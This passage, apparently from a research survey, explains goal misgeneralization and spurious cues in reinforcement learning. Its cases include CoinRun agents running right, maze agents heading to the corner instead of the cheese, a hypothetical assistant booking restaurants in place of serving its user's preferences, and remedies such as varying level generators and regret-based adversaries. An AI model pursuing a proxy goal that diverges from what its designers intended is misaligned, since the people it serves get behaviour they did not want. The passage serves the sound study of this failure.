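Raileanu and Fergus gave the actor and the critic separate networks, and then also trained the actor's features so that another network couldn't tell which of two moments in an episode came first. Most of the benefit came from the separate networks, which kept the critic's features away from the actor. On a scale where standard PPO scores 100, they raised the average on Procgen's test levels to 162.3. Phasic policy gradient, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, scored 152.2, even though it did better on the training levels (144.5 against 131.0). Also removing the information about time raised the test score only to 163.7, a difference well within the variation between runs.

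### Reading the score instead of watching the game

When no one can write down the reward, researchers sometimes train a network to predict it. A score on the screen makes that task much too easy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained such models on two Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the model was most sensitive to the ball, but in the submarine game Seaquest it was most sensitive to the score display.

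The reason was that Seaquest updates its score in the same image in which the reward arrives, while Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help the model. The Seaquest model only has to detect that some pixels have changed, without reading the digits. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became very noisy.

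The effect on behaviour was smaller than this suggests. An agent trained on the Seaquest model's predictions earned 712 with the score displayed and 540 without it. But an agent trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods can show when a model's output depends on a feature, but not whether an agent trained on that output will still behave well once the feature is removed.

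They recommend removing the score from such experiments. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* had already done this in 2018, painting over the score with a constant black background. The seals software, a set of environments for testing reward learning, includes a tool that hides chosen rectangles of the screen, for use on a score or a count of enemy ships. (Other researchers have built modified Atari games, including one that freezes the score at zero.)

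### What the end of an episode gives away

The clock and the score are visible on the screen, but information about reward can also leak less visibly through the rules for ending an episode. A simulated robot's episode may end when the robot falls over, and a driving task's episode may end when the car reaches the top of the hill. The designer chose those rules with the task in mind, so they reveal part of the goal.

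*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of +1 for every step it stays alive and nothing when it dies. The agent will get a high score in Breakout, even though it isn't rewarded for breaking bricks, because surviving in that game requires hitting the ball. If the reward for each step is negative, the agent will try to end the episode as fast as it can.

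This matters most in research on agents that learn from human feedback or demonstrations, where a leak can make a poor method look good. A method that has learned only to give positive rewards will appear to work on any task in which failure ends the episode. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tests that detect this bias. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the agent should stay in the first and leave early in the second. A method with a built-in bias towards positive or negative rewards will fail one of them.

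*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) kept episode endings from leaking information about the task by hiding them from the agent. The Atari games still restarted after the character died, but the agent received no signal of this and experienced one continuous episode. In the robot tasks, the researchers removed variable-length episodes, so human feedback was the agent's only guide to what it should do. The documentation for `imitation`, a software library for this kind of research, warns that results from variable-length episodes can be deeply misleading.

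An informative ending is less of a problem for an agent that receives the true reward, since the reward already provides the same information. Elapsed time can still be a misleading cue if all the training episodes have the same length, like the 25-step episodes in Shah and colleagues' monster game. One simple check is to train an agent that observes only the current step number and see how well it does.

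### When the agent's own habits create the cue

The cues so far have come from the game or its generator, but Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create one itself. They call this policy confounding. The agent's policy affects both what it sees now and what it will see later, so the two become correlated even when nothing in the environment links them.

One of their examples is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which goal is the right one. The agent gets +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. After the first square, it sees only its own location, though it can remember what it saw earlier.

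An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because its location doesn't reveal it. Once the agent has learned the task, it goes up from the start when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then takes the shortest path. Being on the upper path now means the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and choose its goal by location alone. It will be right every time as long as it keeps to its routes.

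Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that makes the agent slide between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembered the signal could still reach the right goal, but the agents trained with PPO often didn't. Their return in the icy maze at first rose along with their return in the normal maze, then fell with further training as they settled into fixed routes.

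Inspecting the environment would not have revealed this cue, because the signal is random, both goals can be reached by many routes, and location predicts the right goal only for an agent with these habits. Suau and colleagues count the Sonic timer as another case, since the time on the clock corresponds to a place in the level only if the agent always plays the level the same way. They contrast this with the coin and cheese experiments, where the researchers built the correlation into the levels.

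PPO is especially prone to this problem because it learns only from episodes played by its current policy. Deep Q-learning (DQN) learns from a store of past experience, and it did well with and without the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. With a store of 10,000 steps, the old wandering episodes dropped out and the agent got worse on the ice. It recovered when Suau and colleagues made it keep taking a random action 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but random actions weren't enough in another of their environments, a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other.

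### The advantage function and rare experience

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses the corridor again. The agent earns +1 for picking up the key and then opening the door. In training it always starts close to the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it nears the door, and it may learn to head for the door without checking. In the test it starts beside the door without the key. Unlike in the earlier version, the agent can see whether it is carrying the key, so if it ignores this information, it does so only out of habit.

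Whether the habit forms depends on whether the training update weights actions by Q-value or by advantage. The Q-value is the return expected after an action. The advantage is the Q-value minus the critic's estimate for the situation, or how much better the action was than expected. Both give the same update on average over unlimited data, but they behave differently in small batches, as Suau shows for an agent next to the door whose critic takes only location into account.

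| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it, however good the policy is. Training on Q-values therefore pushes the agent towards the door equally hard after every success, and nearly all of its experience is successes. Training on the advantage instead shrinks the push from a routine success almost to zero and gives a rare failure more weight. Suau proves that this holds generally, because the advantage contains the factor 1 − P, where P is the probability of that state and action given the information the critic uses.

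In experiments with the corridor, the icy maze and one other small environment, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the tests. PPO normally uses advantages too, but it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to most PPO programs rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes their shrinking. When Suau turned the rescaling on in the corridor, the agents again failed the test.

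Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in the corridor but made little difference in the icy maze. They presumably helped in the corridor because they contain more of the rare cases. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and says that using the advantage doesn't guarantee that an agent will attend to the right things. Using the advantage also can't amplify an experience that never happens, so it doesn't help with CoinRun's coin.

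## When a cue that always tracks reward is part of the task

A mouse that has always found cheese in the same corner has never seen that corner empty, so it could not have learned from training that the corner is worthless without cheese. When the mouse runs past cheese placed elsewhere, researchers usually say that it learned the wrong goal. One can also say that it learned its task correctly, because going to the corner was the task in every maze it saw.

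Two imaginary designers train the same network in the same mazes with the same random seed. The first designer's program gives a reward of +1 when the mouse touches the cheese, and the second's gives +1 when it enters the corner. The cheese is in the corner in every maze, and both programs end the episode when the mouse arrives. The two training runs will then match in every image, reward and weight update, so the finished networks will be identical. If the mouse later runs to an empty corner, the first designer has a case of goal misgeneralization and the second has a success, so nothing that happened in training can be what makes the behaviour wrong.

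More mazes of the same kind wouldn't help, so something other than the reward must determine which goal the agent learns. The candidates Shah and colleagues name are chance (such as the random initial weights) and the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization unavoidable in their coin and cheese games unless those biases happen to match what the designer intended.

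The argument only works when the cue tracks reward perfectly. In Shah and colleagues' monster game, apples earned reward and shields never did, even in the 25-step episodes. The agent that overvalued shields had the information it needed, so it did make a mistake about its training, though one that lost it little reward.

### Rewards that no maze could separate

A distinction from inverse reinforcement learning helps clarify whether two goals that always earn the same reward really differ. In that field, an observer watches an agent behave and tries to work out what reward it is maximising. Usually many rewards fit the behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons for this.

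They call the first representational unidentifiability. An agent whose four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one whose states are worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, in every possible environment. In general, a reward R and the reward αR + c, with α positive, lead to the same optimal behaviour, so no experiment could separate them and nothing hangs on the choice. (This holds for agents that go on acting forever. If reaching the goal ends the episode, adding a constant to every step can make it worth hurrying or dawdling.)

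Experimental unidentifiability, by contrast, comes from the environments that the observer has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also put some value on a square y and pass through it when that adds no steps. When they redraw the walls, one new layout reveals that y is rewarding too, and another reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

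An experimenter who can build any environment can remove this second kind of ambiguity quickly. In Amin and Singh's method, the agent first chooses between pairs of states. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the experimenter finds the worst state the same way. Then, for all the other states at once, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. For 64 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 19 experiments: 6 to find the best state, 6 to find the worst, and 7 for the gambles.

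The cheese and the corner are separable in this sense, since one maze with the cheese elsewhere is enough to distinguish them. A designer who wants the cheese is therefore making a real distinction. But Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and if a state records only which square the mouse is on, the corner and the cheese are the same state, and changing the walls can't separate them. The state also has to record where the cheese is. Whether anyone can find the difference therefore depends on what the generator can move.

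None of this shows that the cheese is the right goal. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that a finite set of observations always fits more than one hypothesis. In Nelson Goodman's example, something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Grue looks contrived, but the corner of a maze doesn't, and it may well be a simpler goal than the cheese for a network that receives only pixels.

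In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg examines an argument by Gabbrielle Johnson that starts from the same problem. Johnson reasons that any inference beyond the data needs assumptions the data can't supply, that choosing these assumptions draws on social and ethical values, and that learning algorithms are therefore value-laden. Sterkenburg finds parts of this argument hasty, because engineers also have epistemic reasons for their choices, meaning reasons to do with getting things right. Sterkenburg still agrees that other values inevitably come in, but attributes them to the engineers' choices, not the algorithm's. In the maze, epistemic reasons seem to give little support for choosing the cheese over the corner. Both goals fit the training data perfectly, simplicity may favour the corner, and the remaining reason to prefer the cheese is that somebody wants the mouse to fetch it.

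### Writing the intention down before training

That somebody can say so in advance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a spurious correlation informally as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. Their examples come from text. If a program rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" shouldn't change its rating. They write z for the aspect that shouldn't matter and X(z) for the input as it would have been with that aspect set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

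f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

The designer can then express the intention as a list of changes under which this equation should hold. The list also needs changes that should alter the mouse's behavior, since a mouse that never moves would pass every test that checks only whether behavior stays the same. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes both kinds of test. Invariance tests change something causally unrelated to the right answer, and sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse that answer.

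For the mouse, the entries on the list might be that it should end up at the cheese if someone repaints the corner, mirrors the maze or moves the cheese to another square. The entries have to specify where the mouse ends up, not which moves it makes, because mirroring the maze reverses the correct moves.

Such a list is easier to check with a level generator than with text. Veitch and colleagues usually can't observe how the same review would have read with one aspect changed, so they enforce a statistical condition that any invariant predictor must satisfy, though other predictors can satisfy it too. A generator that exposes the cheese's position as a setting can produce the changed version directly, by using the same seed and moving only the cheese.

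A designer with such a list can call the run to the empty corner a failure by a standard set in advance, so "wrong goal" is not only a judgment made in hindsight. The list doesn't show that the mouse misread its training, because the mouse never received it. An entry such as "the cheese may move" affects what the mouse learns only if the designer uses it to change the levels or the learner. The two positions are compatible because the list specifies which behaviour is wanted, while the two identical training runs show that the reward in those levels couldn't have specified it.

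### Disputes over the word "spurious"

The usual statistical meaning of "spurious" does not depend on intention. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one that arises by coincidence or because a third factor influences both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that few researchers apply that meaning. Of the 287 papers they classified, 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The others used different criteria, often more than one: whether the correlation generalises to new data (44%), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it is harmful (28%), and whether a human would use it (18%).

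Bell and Wang illustrate the difference with a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. One can object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that it won't help at another hospital, that no doctor would diagnose this way, or that patients could be harmed. Each objection suggests a different test and fix. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", a relation between the data and somebody's expectations.

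Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, complain that the word covers two different things. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" is different, because no one can judge a sentence without it, though a model shouldn't judge by it alone. They define two probabilities for a feature and an outcome:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would change if the feature changed, in cases where both are present.
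- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the outcome, in cases where both are absent.

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency. By this measure, both the director's name and "not" are spurious, but only "not" is necessary. They admit that the definition may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any feature.

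Correlation alone is not an adequate criterion either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that it can mislead in both directions. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a good review even though swapping the dish would leave the sentiment unchanged. And if exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones contain a negation that reverses the adjective, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts anything by itself, although changing either one reverses the meaning. The same could happen in a game where a gate opens only when two levers match. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the particular task.

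Comparative psychologists have an older and less loaded term for such cues, "unintended cues". Geirhos et al. (2020) describe animals that seemed remarkably good at telling colours apart until experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The smell did identify the colour, so it was not a false cue, and "unintended" is the better word because it defines the cue by what the experimenter meant to test.

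### Four cues under four criteria

These debates yield four criteria for judging whether a cue in a game is spurious or part of the task. The first is the designer's intention. The second is an intervention in which the experimenter changes the cue but leaves the reward on the same object, and counts the cue as spurious if the object still gives reward. The third is causal relevance, or whether the cue affects the agent's chances of getting the reward. The fourth is a forecast of whether the cue will keep predicting reward in deployment.

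The table applies them to CoinRun's rightward movement, a maze whose goal always has walls on three sides, a goal that is always a yellow line, and a building whose exit is always behind a door.

| Cue | Designer's intention | Change the cue, keep the reward | Causal relevance | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right | Spurious if the coin is the goal | Spurious: the coin still pays in a mirrored level | Relevant, as the agent starts at the far left | Holds until a coin lies off the route |
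| Walls around the goal | Spurious as a goal | Spurious: the goal still pays without them | Relevant to the route but not to the reward | Holds until the goal stands in the open |
| Colour against shape | Open until the designer chooses | Both spurious | Neither causes the reward | Holds until the two come apart |
| Door to the exit | Intended as a means, spurious as a goal | Spurious if the door moves, necessary if it disappears | Relevant | Holds until a door leads elsewhere |

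An agent in CoinRun has to move right to leave the start, but whether moving right is enough to get the coin depends on where the coin is. When the coin is at the end of the level, moving right is enough for any agent that survives the trip. When coins were placed randomly, Armstrong and colleagues' script of random rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.5% of levels, which puts the spuriousness of moving right very roughly at 0.45. This number depends on the set of levels as well as the cue, so a habit that is harmless in one set can be harmful in another.

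The walls around the goal can be a useful cue even though they don't produce the reward and an empty dead end gives none. A mouse that could see only a few squares around it would do well to search dead ends first, as long as later mazes came from the same generator. Bell and Wang give a similar example about tides. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable and one could use either to predict the other.

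When the reward is always on a yellow line, the intervention can't determine whether colour or shape is the spurious cue. An experimenter can repaint the line red or turn it into a yellow gem, leaving the reward on it each time, and will find colour spurious in the first case and shape in the second. Langosco and colleagues put a red line and a yellow gem in the same maze, a test that can show a failure only once someone has decided which object should carry the reward. They therefore call the agent's choice of the gem goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines". A designer who asked for "the yellow line" may never have considered whether colour or shape mattered more. Without that prior choice, neither preference is an error, and there is no good answer to the claim that the cue is part of the task.

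The door is the hardest case to test. An agent that heads for the door is doing what the designer wants, and it ought to change its behaviour if someone bricks the door up. A test that expects it to carry on as before would fail a good agent. The problem would be an agent that values doors for their own sake, much as the agent in the game of keys and chests valued keys, which Langosco and colleagues classify as an instrumental goal. A test could expose such an agent by adding a second door that leads somewhere else, such as a cupboard.

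Separating the cue from the reward adds something new to the level, and the agent may fail because of the novelty. Joshi and colleagues ran into this problem with a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. To test whether it predicted yes whenever the two sentences shared most of their words, they used pairs that shared their words but for which the right answer was no. Its accuracy was 56.2% on one such set and 93.6% on another. The set with the lower accuracy also contained constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, which may explain part of the gap.

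Only the designer's intention can settle whether the agent should use doors or seek them, or whether it should go by colour or shape. The designer therefore has to decide what they intend, and the other criteria can help. Veitch and colleagues likewise say that each analyst must judge what counts as spurious for a particular use. The audit in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) flags questions that a model could answer without looking at the picture, and the designer can then diversify the answers, rewrite the question or accept the bias. In the same way, a designer can legitimately accept the corner as part of the mouse's task, but must then keep the cheese there in every maze where the mouse will be used.

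## The case for varying the generator, and how much variation is enough

A designer who wants the mouse to fetch the cheese wherever it is can move the cheese out of the corner in some of the training mazes. Going to the cheese then earns more reward than going to the corner. This requires a generator that can move the cheese and a reward function that is still correct when the cheese moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions, and they warn that the reward function may be wrong in these unusual levels.

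Adding more levels from the same generator is no substitute for varying the generator. Langosco and colleagues concluded from their CoinRun results that the levels needed "diversity of a different sort".

Moving the goal also means the designer doesn't have to guess which proxy the agent would otherwise learn. Placing the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level separates it from the end wall, rightward movement and the time it takes to cross the level. It doesn't remove cues that move with the coin, such as its colour.

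### Two ways to move the goal

The designer can leave most levels as they were and place the goal at random in the rest. If α is the share of levels with a moved goal, the agent trains on this mixture:

training levels = (1 − α) × ordinary levels + α × levels with the goal moved

Alternatively, the designer can widen the region in which the goal may appear, and apply the new rule to every level.

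Agents learn different things from the two methods. A mixture seldom moves the goal but can put it anywhere when it does, while a widened region usually moves it, but never far. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a 5 by 5 block, it is off the corner square in 96% of mazes, so a mouse that runs to that square and stays there will do badly. But a mouse that runs to the general area and then looks for cheese will do very well, and it may still ignore cheese on the other side of the maze.

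Researchers have tried both methods, and a third that applies to cues from timing.

| Game | What varied in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at a random spot in a share of levels | 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more helped further |
| CoinRun | Coin anywhere in the last part of every level | The last 20% of the level was enough |
| Procgen Maze | Cheese anywhere in a corner region 1 to 16 squares wide | Agents relied on location until the region was quite large |
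| Gridworld, cheese usually in the corner | Cheese at a random spot in a share of levels | About 10% needed |
| Gridworld, keys and chests | Many keys and few chests in a share of levels | About 10% needed |
| Gridworld, cheese usually on a dish | Cheese and dish apart in a share of levels | About 1% needed |
| Monster game | Length of the episode | 25 steps too short, 100 enough |

### The measurements in CoinRun and the mazes

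Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of each agent's training levels. They counted each agent's capability failures in levels like its training levels, and its goal failures in levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Random placement in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, reduced goal failures, and agents trained with larger shares did better still. The researchers tested no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described the 2% share as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is a little stronger than the original finding.

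Shah and colleagues instead widened the region where the coin could appear. Their generator picked a horizontal position between some chosen point and the end of the level, then dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. They trained ten agents for each range and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they probably collected coins only by accident.

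The maze results were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents performed better as the region grew, but they kept heading for the corner even when it no longer predicted the reward perfectly, which somewhat surprised the researchers. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, a 5 by 5 region covers 4% of the grid and a 16 by 16 region covers 41%. The network trained on the 5 by 5 region reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues examined 15 of these networks, each trained on a different region size, and found that the distances that predicted this network's choices mostly predicted the others' too.

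Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the most systematic measurements, in three small gridworld games. Each game has one generator that makes ordinary levels and another that makes mostly distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of training levels from the second generator between 0.001% and 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They used domain randomization, which draws fresh levels from one fixed distribution throughout training. In the dish game, the cheese and a dish lie on the same square in ordinary levels. Touching either ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward.

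At shares below those in the table, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they earned little reward, but they competently reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so lack of skill doesn't explain the low scores.

In the monster game, training on episodes longer than the original 25 steps was enough, with no change to the layout. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had time left after destroying the monsters, so they learned that shields are useless without monsters. When Shah and colleagues tested these agents on 200-step episodes, the agents behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. The experiment included no training lengths between 25 and 100 steps, so the shortest sufficient length is unknown.

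### Why a small share can leave the proxy almost optimal

In practice, training stops at a policy that is good but not perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε, and count a policy as near-optimal if its average training return is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem concerns the usual aim of reinforcement learning, maximising expected return over a fixed distribution of levels.

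Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, the theorem guarantees that some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. Its return there falls short of the best possible by more than β × C, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and C is the margin of regret that defines a distinguishing level.

The proof constructs such a policy. In non-distinguishing levels, it does whatever is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy in a way that does badly at the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, which gives the second part of the result.

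Suppose a perfect mouse earns 1 in each of 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the corner in all but ten of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. Distinguishing levels make up 1% of the mazes, so with a tolerance of 2% this mouse counts as near-optimal. If the cheese is out of the corner in 90% of the mazes where the mouse is later used, its average return drops to 0.10.

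Moving the cheese in a share of mazes above the tolerance doesn't guarantee that the mouse learns the intended goal. If the designer moves it in 3% of the mazes, a mouse that misses it in all of them loses 0.03 and no longer counts as near-optimal, but one that misses it in two thirds of them loses 0.02 and still does. At a share of 10%, a mouse within the tolerance can miss the cheese in at most a fifth of the moved mazes. In general, the limit is the tolerance divided by the share, ε/α, so it falls gradually as the share rises. This fits the CoinRun result, where a share of 2% helped a great deal and larger shares helped more.

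The theorem shows only that a proxy-following policy would pass as near-optimal. It doesn't show that training will find that policy rather than one that follows the cheese, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they did not try to model the learner's biases. A designer also can't know a training run's ε in advance. The theorem therefore explains why a small share may fail, but a designer can't use it to determine whether 1% counts as small.

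If the explanation is right, longer training should reduce the share an agent needs, because it brings the agent closer to the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish game. With a share of 0.1%, the agents misgeneralized after the usual 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. With smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps made little difference. Longer training therefore takes a lot of extra compute to make up for a generator that rarely moves the goal.

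### Why the amounts differ

The 2% from CoinRun is the share of levels with a random coin, while the 20% is the width of the region, and the wider region puts the coin away from the end in most levels. Langosco and colleagues also trained with PPO, a network without memory and 100,000 levels, while Shah and colleagues used another algorithm, a network with memory and about 100 million levels. Nobody has compared the two methods with everything else held equal.

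The number of different distinguishing levels doesn't seem to explain the range from 1% to 10% either. In the gridworlds, each update used a fresh batch of 256 games, and 200 million steps gave about 6,100 updates. A 1% share therefore included roughly 16,000 different mazes with moved cheese, eight times as many as the 2,000 CoinRun levels with random coins, but the agent still ran to the corner.

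Part of the explanation is probably how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy in each distinguishing level. The average regret in training is the share of such levels multiplied by the average regret in them, so a mild mistake needs a larger share to produce the same pressure against the proxy. In the game of keys and chests, an agent that collects too many keys mainly loses time. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps lowers the value of the next chest by only about 2%, unless the episode ends before the agent reaches it.

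That can't explain the corner case, since a mouse that waits in the corner gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse may simply have more left to learn. In the dish game, the cheese and dish appear all over the maze even in ordinary levels, so the mouse learns to reach any square and only has to switch from one object to the other. A mouse that has always gone to the corner has had little practice going anywhere else. CoinRun agents need to change less, because they already pass close to many of the moved coins. No experiment has tested this explanation.

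How much variation is enough also depends on how prominent the cue is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position in six channels of the agent's input, while the cheese had one. When they gave the dish only one channel, domain randomization was fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding channels made the agents much more likely to pursue the dish. A share that works for a faint cue may therefore not be enough for a conspicuous one. Some features are also more salient to a network than others. Brown and Young's agents, for example, generally followed shape more than colour.

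The difference between the two widened regions may come from what the agent sees. CoinRun's picture scrolls with the character, so a coin in the last fifth of the level looks much like a coin anywhere else. The maze agent sees the whole maze in one picture, so cheese outside the training region appears in a part of the picture where it has never been. If so, a widened region works well when positions outside it look to the agent like positions inside it. Otherwise, the designer should let the goal appear everywhere.

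Abdel Sadek and colleagues also combined the methods by moving the cheese in only some of the mazes, and only within a region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly at every region size, even when the region covered the whole maze. The share of mazes with moved cheese was evidently too small in all these runs, so they don't show how wide the region would have to be if every maze followed the new rule.

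Quantities other than the share can also have a threshold. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that a misleading cue in the prompt made language models call an unnecessary tool only if the models had already learned to use that tool well.

### Designers vary only what they think of

Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty in having to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. The coin was an easy case because the researchers already knew what was wrong. They contrast it with features that stay fixed throughout training and that nobody thinks of as features. In their hypothetical example, an assistant is trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. The user always met friends in restaurants then, so the assistant learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange what the user prefers. The absence of a pandemic was a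 fixed feature that nobody varied in training.

One reply is that a designer can vary the generator's settings without knowing which ones matter. The designer can randomize, in some levels, every setting the generator exposes unless there is a reason to keep it fixed. The usual reason is that randomizing it would make some levels trivial or impossible, but a few such levels in a hundred would do little harm. Some methods also raise the share of useful levels automatically, so the designer doesn't have to choose that share well.

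This reply works only for settings the generator already has. If it has no setting for the coin's position, someone must notice that the position is fixed and write code to vary it. The pandemic example is harder still, because the world itself lacked the variation. The objection therefore limits what varying the generator can achieve, but it doesn't justify leaving a known cue in place.

### Pairs of settings

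Even a designer with a complete list of artifacts may have to vary settings together. Suppose the cheese is usually both in the corner and on a dish, and touching an empty dish does nothing. In some training mazes the cheese is on the dish but away from the corner, and in others it is in the corner but off the dish. A mouse that checks the dish first and then the corner will find the cheese in every training maze, with only a small delay. It fails only when the cheese is in neither place, which never happens in training.

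Twenty settings form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so it is impractical for a designer to write a separate rule for each.

Choosing settings independently at random avoids most of that work. If each of the twenty settings independently differs from its default in 10% of levels, then any given pair differs together in 1% of levels and any given three in 0.1%, without anyone having to list them. Whether that is enough depends on the cue. A share of 1% was enough for the dish but too small for the corner, and 0.1% was too small even for the dish without extra training. Higher rates would help, but even at 10%, only 12% of levels would have all twenty settings at their defaults. A designer who wants most levels to stay ordinary can therefore cover single settings and perhaps pairs, but not every larger combination.

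### Every new rule has regularities of its own

A generator that places the goal at random still follows rules that create regularities in its levels. Shah and colleagues' coins always rest on something solid, and a similar regularity led Trinh and colleagues' helper to ask for help near ledges. Procgen's mazes never contain loops and the mouse always starts at the bottom left, and moving the cheese does not change either of these.

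The gridworlds show how easily a new regularity can appear by accident. The mouse can't reach the cheese in about 18% of levels when the cheese is in the corner, compared with about 7% when it is at a random spot. This is because a corner square has only two neighbours, and each is a wall with probability ¼, so both are walls in one maze out of sixteen. An inner square has four neighbours, so it is much less likely to be sealed off. The position of the cheese therefore carries some information about whether the level can be solved.

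Most of these leftover regularities are probably harmless. A regularity can support a proxy goal only if an agent that pursues it earns nearly as much reward as one that pursues the intended goal. Solid ground is a clue to the coin's location, but nearly all of the solid ground in a level is empty, so an agent that only sought solid ground would earn very little. The end of the level was a far better proxy because each level had only one end and the coin was always there.

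The risk is greater when a designer replaces one narrow rule with another. In the keys-and-chests game, agents trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did well in such levels, but they did worse than the other agents in levels with three keys and ten chests, which they had never seen. Agents trained on a mixture of both didn't have this weakness. So a designer whose generator always puts the coin on the right shouldn't correct it by simply moving every coin to the middle.

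## The case for an adversary that picks the training levels

A designer who moves the cheese away from the corner in a fixed share of the mazes has to guess the share, and 1% turned out to be too little to stop the mouse from learning to run to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a second program, the adversary, choose levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls short only when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary will find those mazes and make the mouse train on them. The designer doesn't have to identify the corner as the problem. Once the mouse has learned to fetch the cheese in those mazes, the shortfall there disappears, and the adversary switches to the levels where the mouse now does worst.

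### Minimax expected regret

The shortfall is the regret defined earlier. Let G(π, Λ) be the average regret of a policy π over a distribution of levels Λ. Ordinary training keeps Λ fixed. Under minimax expected regret, an idea that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace to Leonard Savage's work on statistical decisions in 1951, the adversary may choose any Λ, and the aim is to find the policy that suffers least from the adversary's best choice:

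minimise over π the value of: max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary can't do better than picking the worst level every time. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 mazes have the cheese out of the corner, the corner mouse's average regret of 0.01 was good enough for ordinary training, but its regret against the adversary is 1, the highest possible.

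If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, the robustness theorem guarantees that its expected return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of deployment levels. The bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution.

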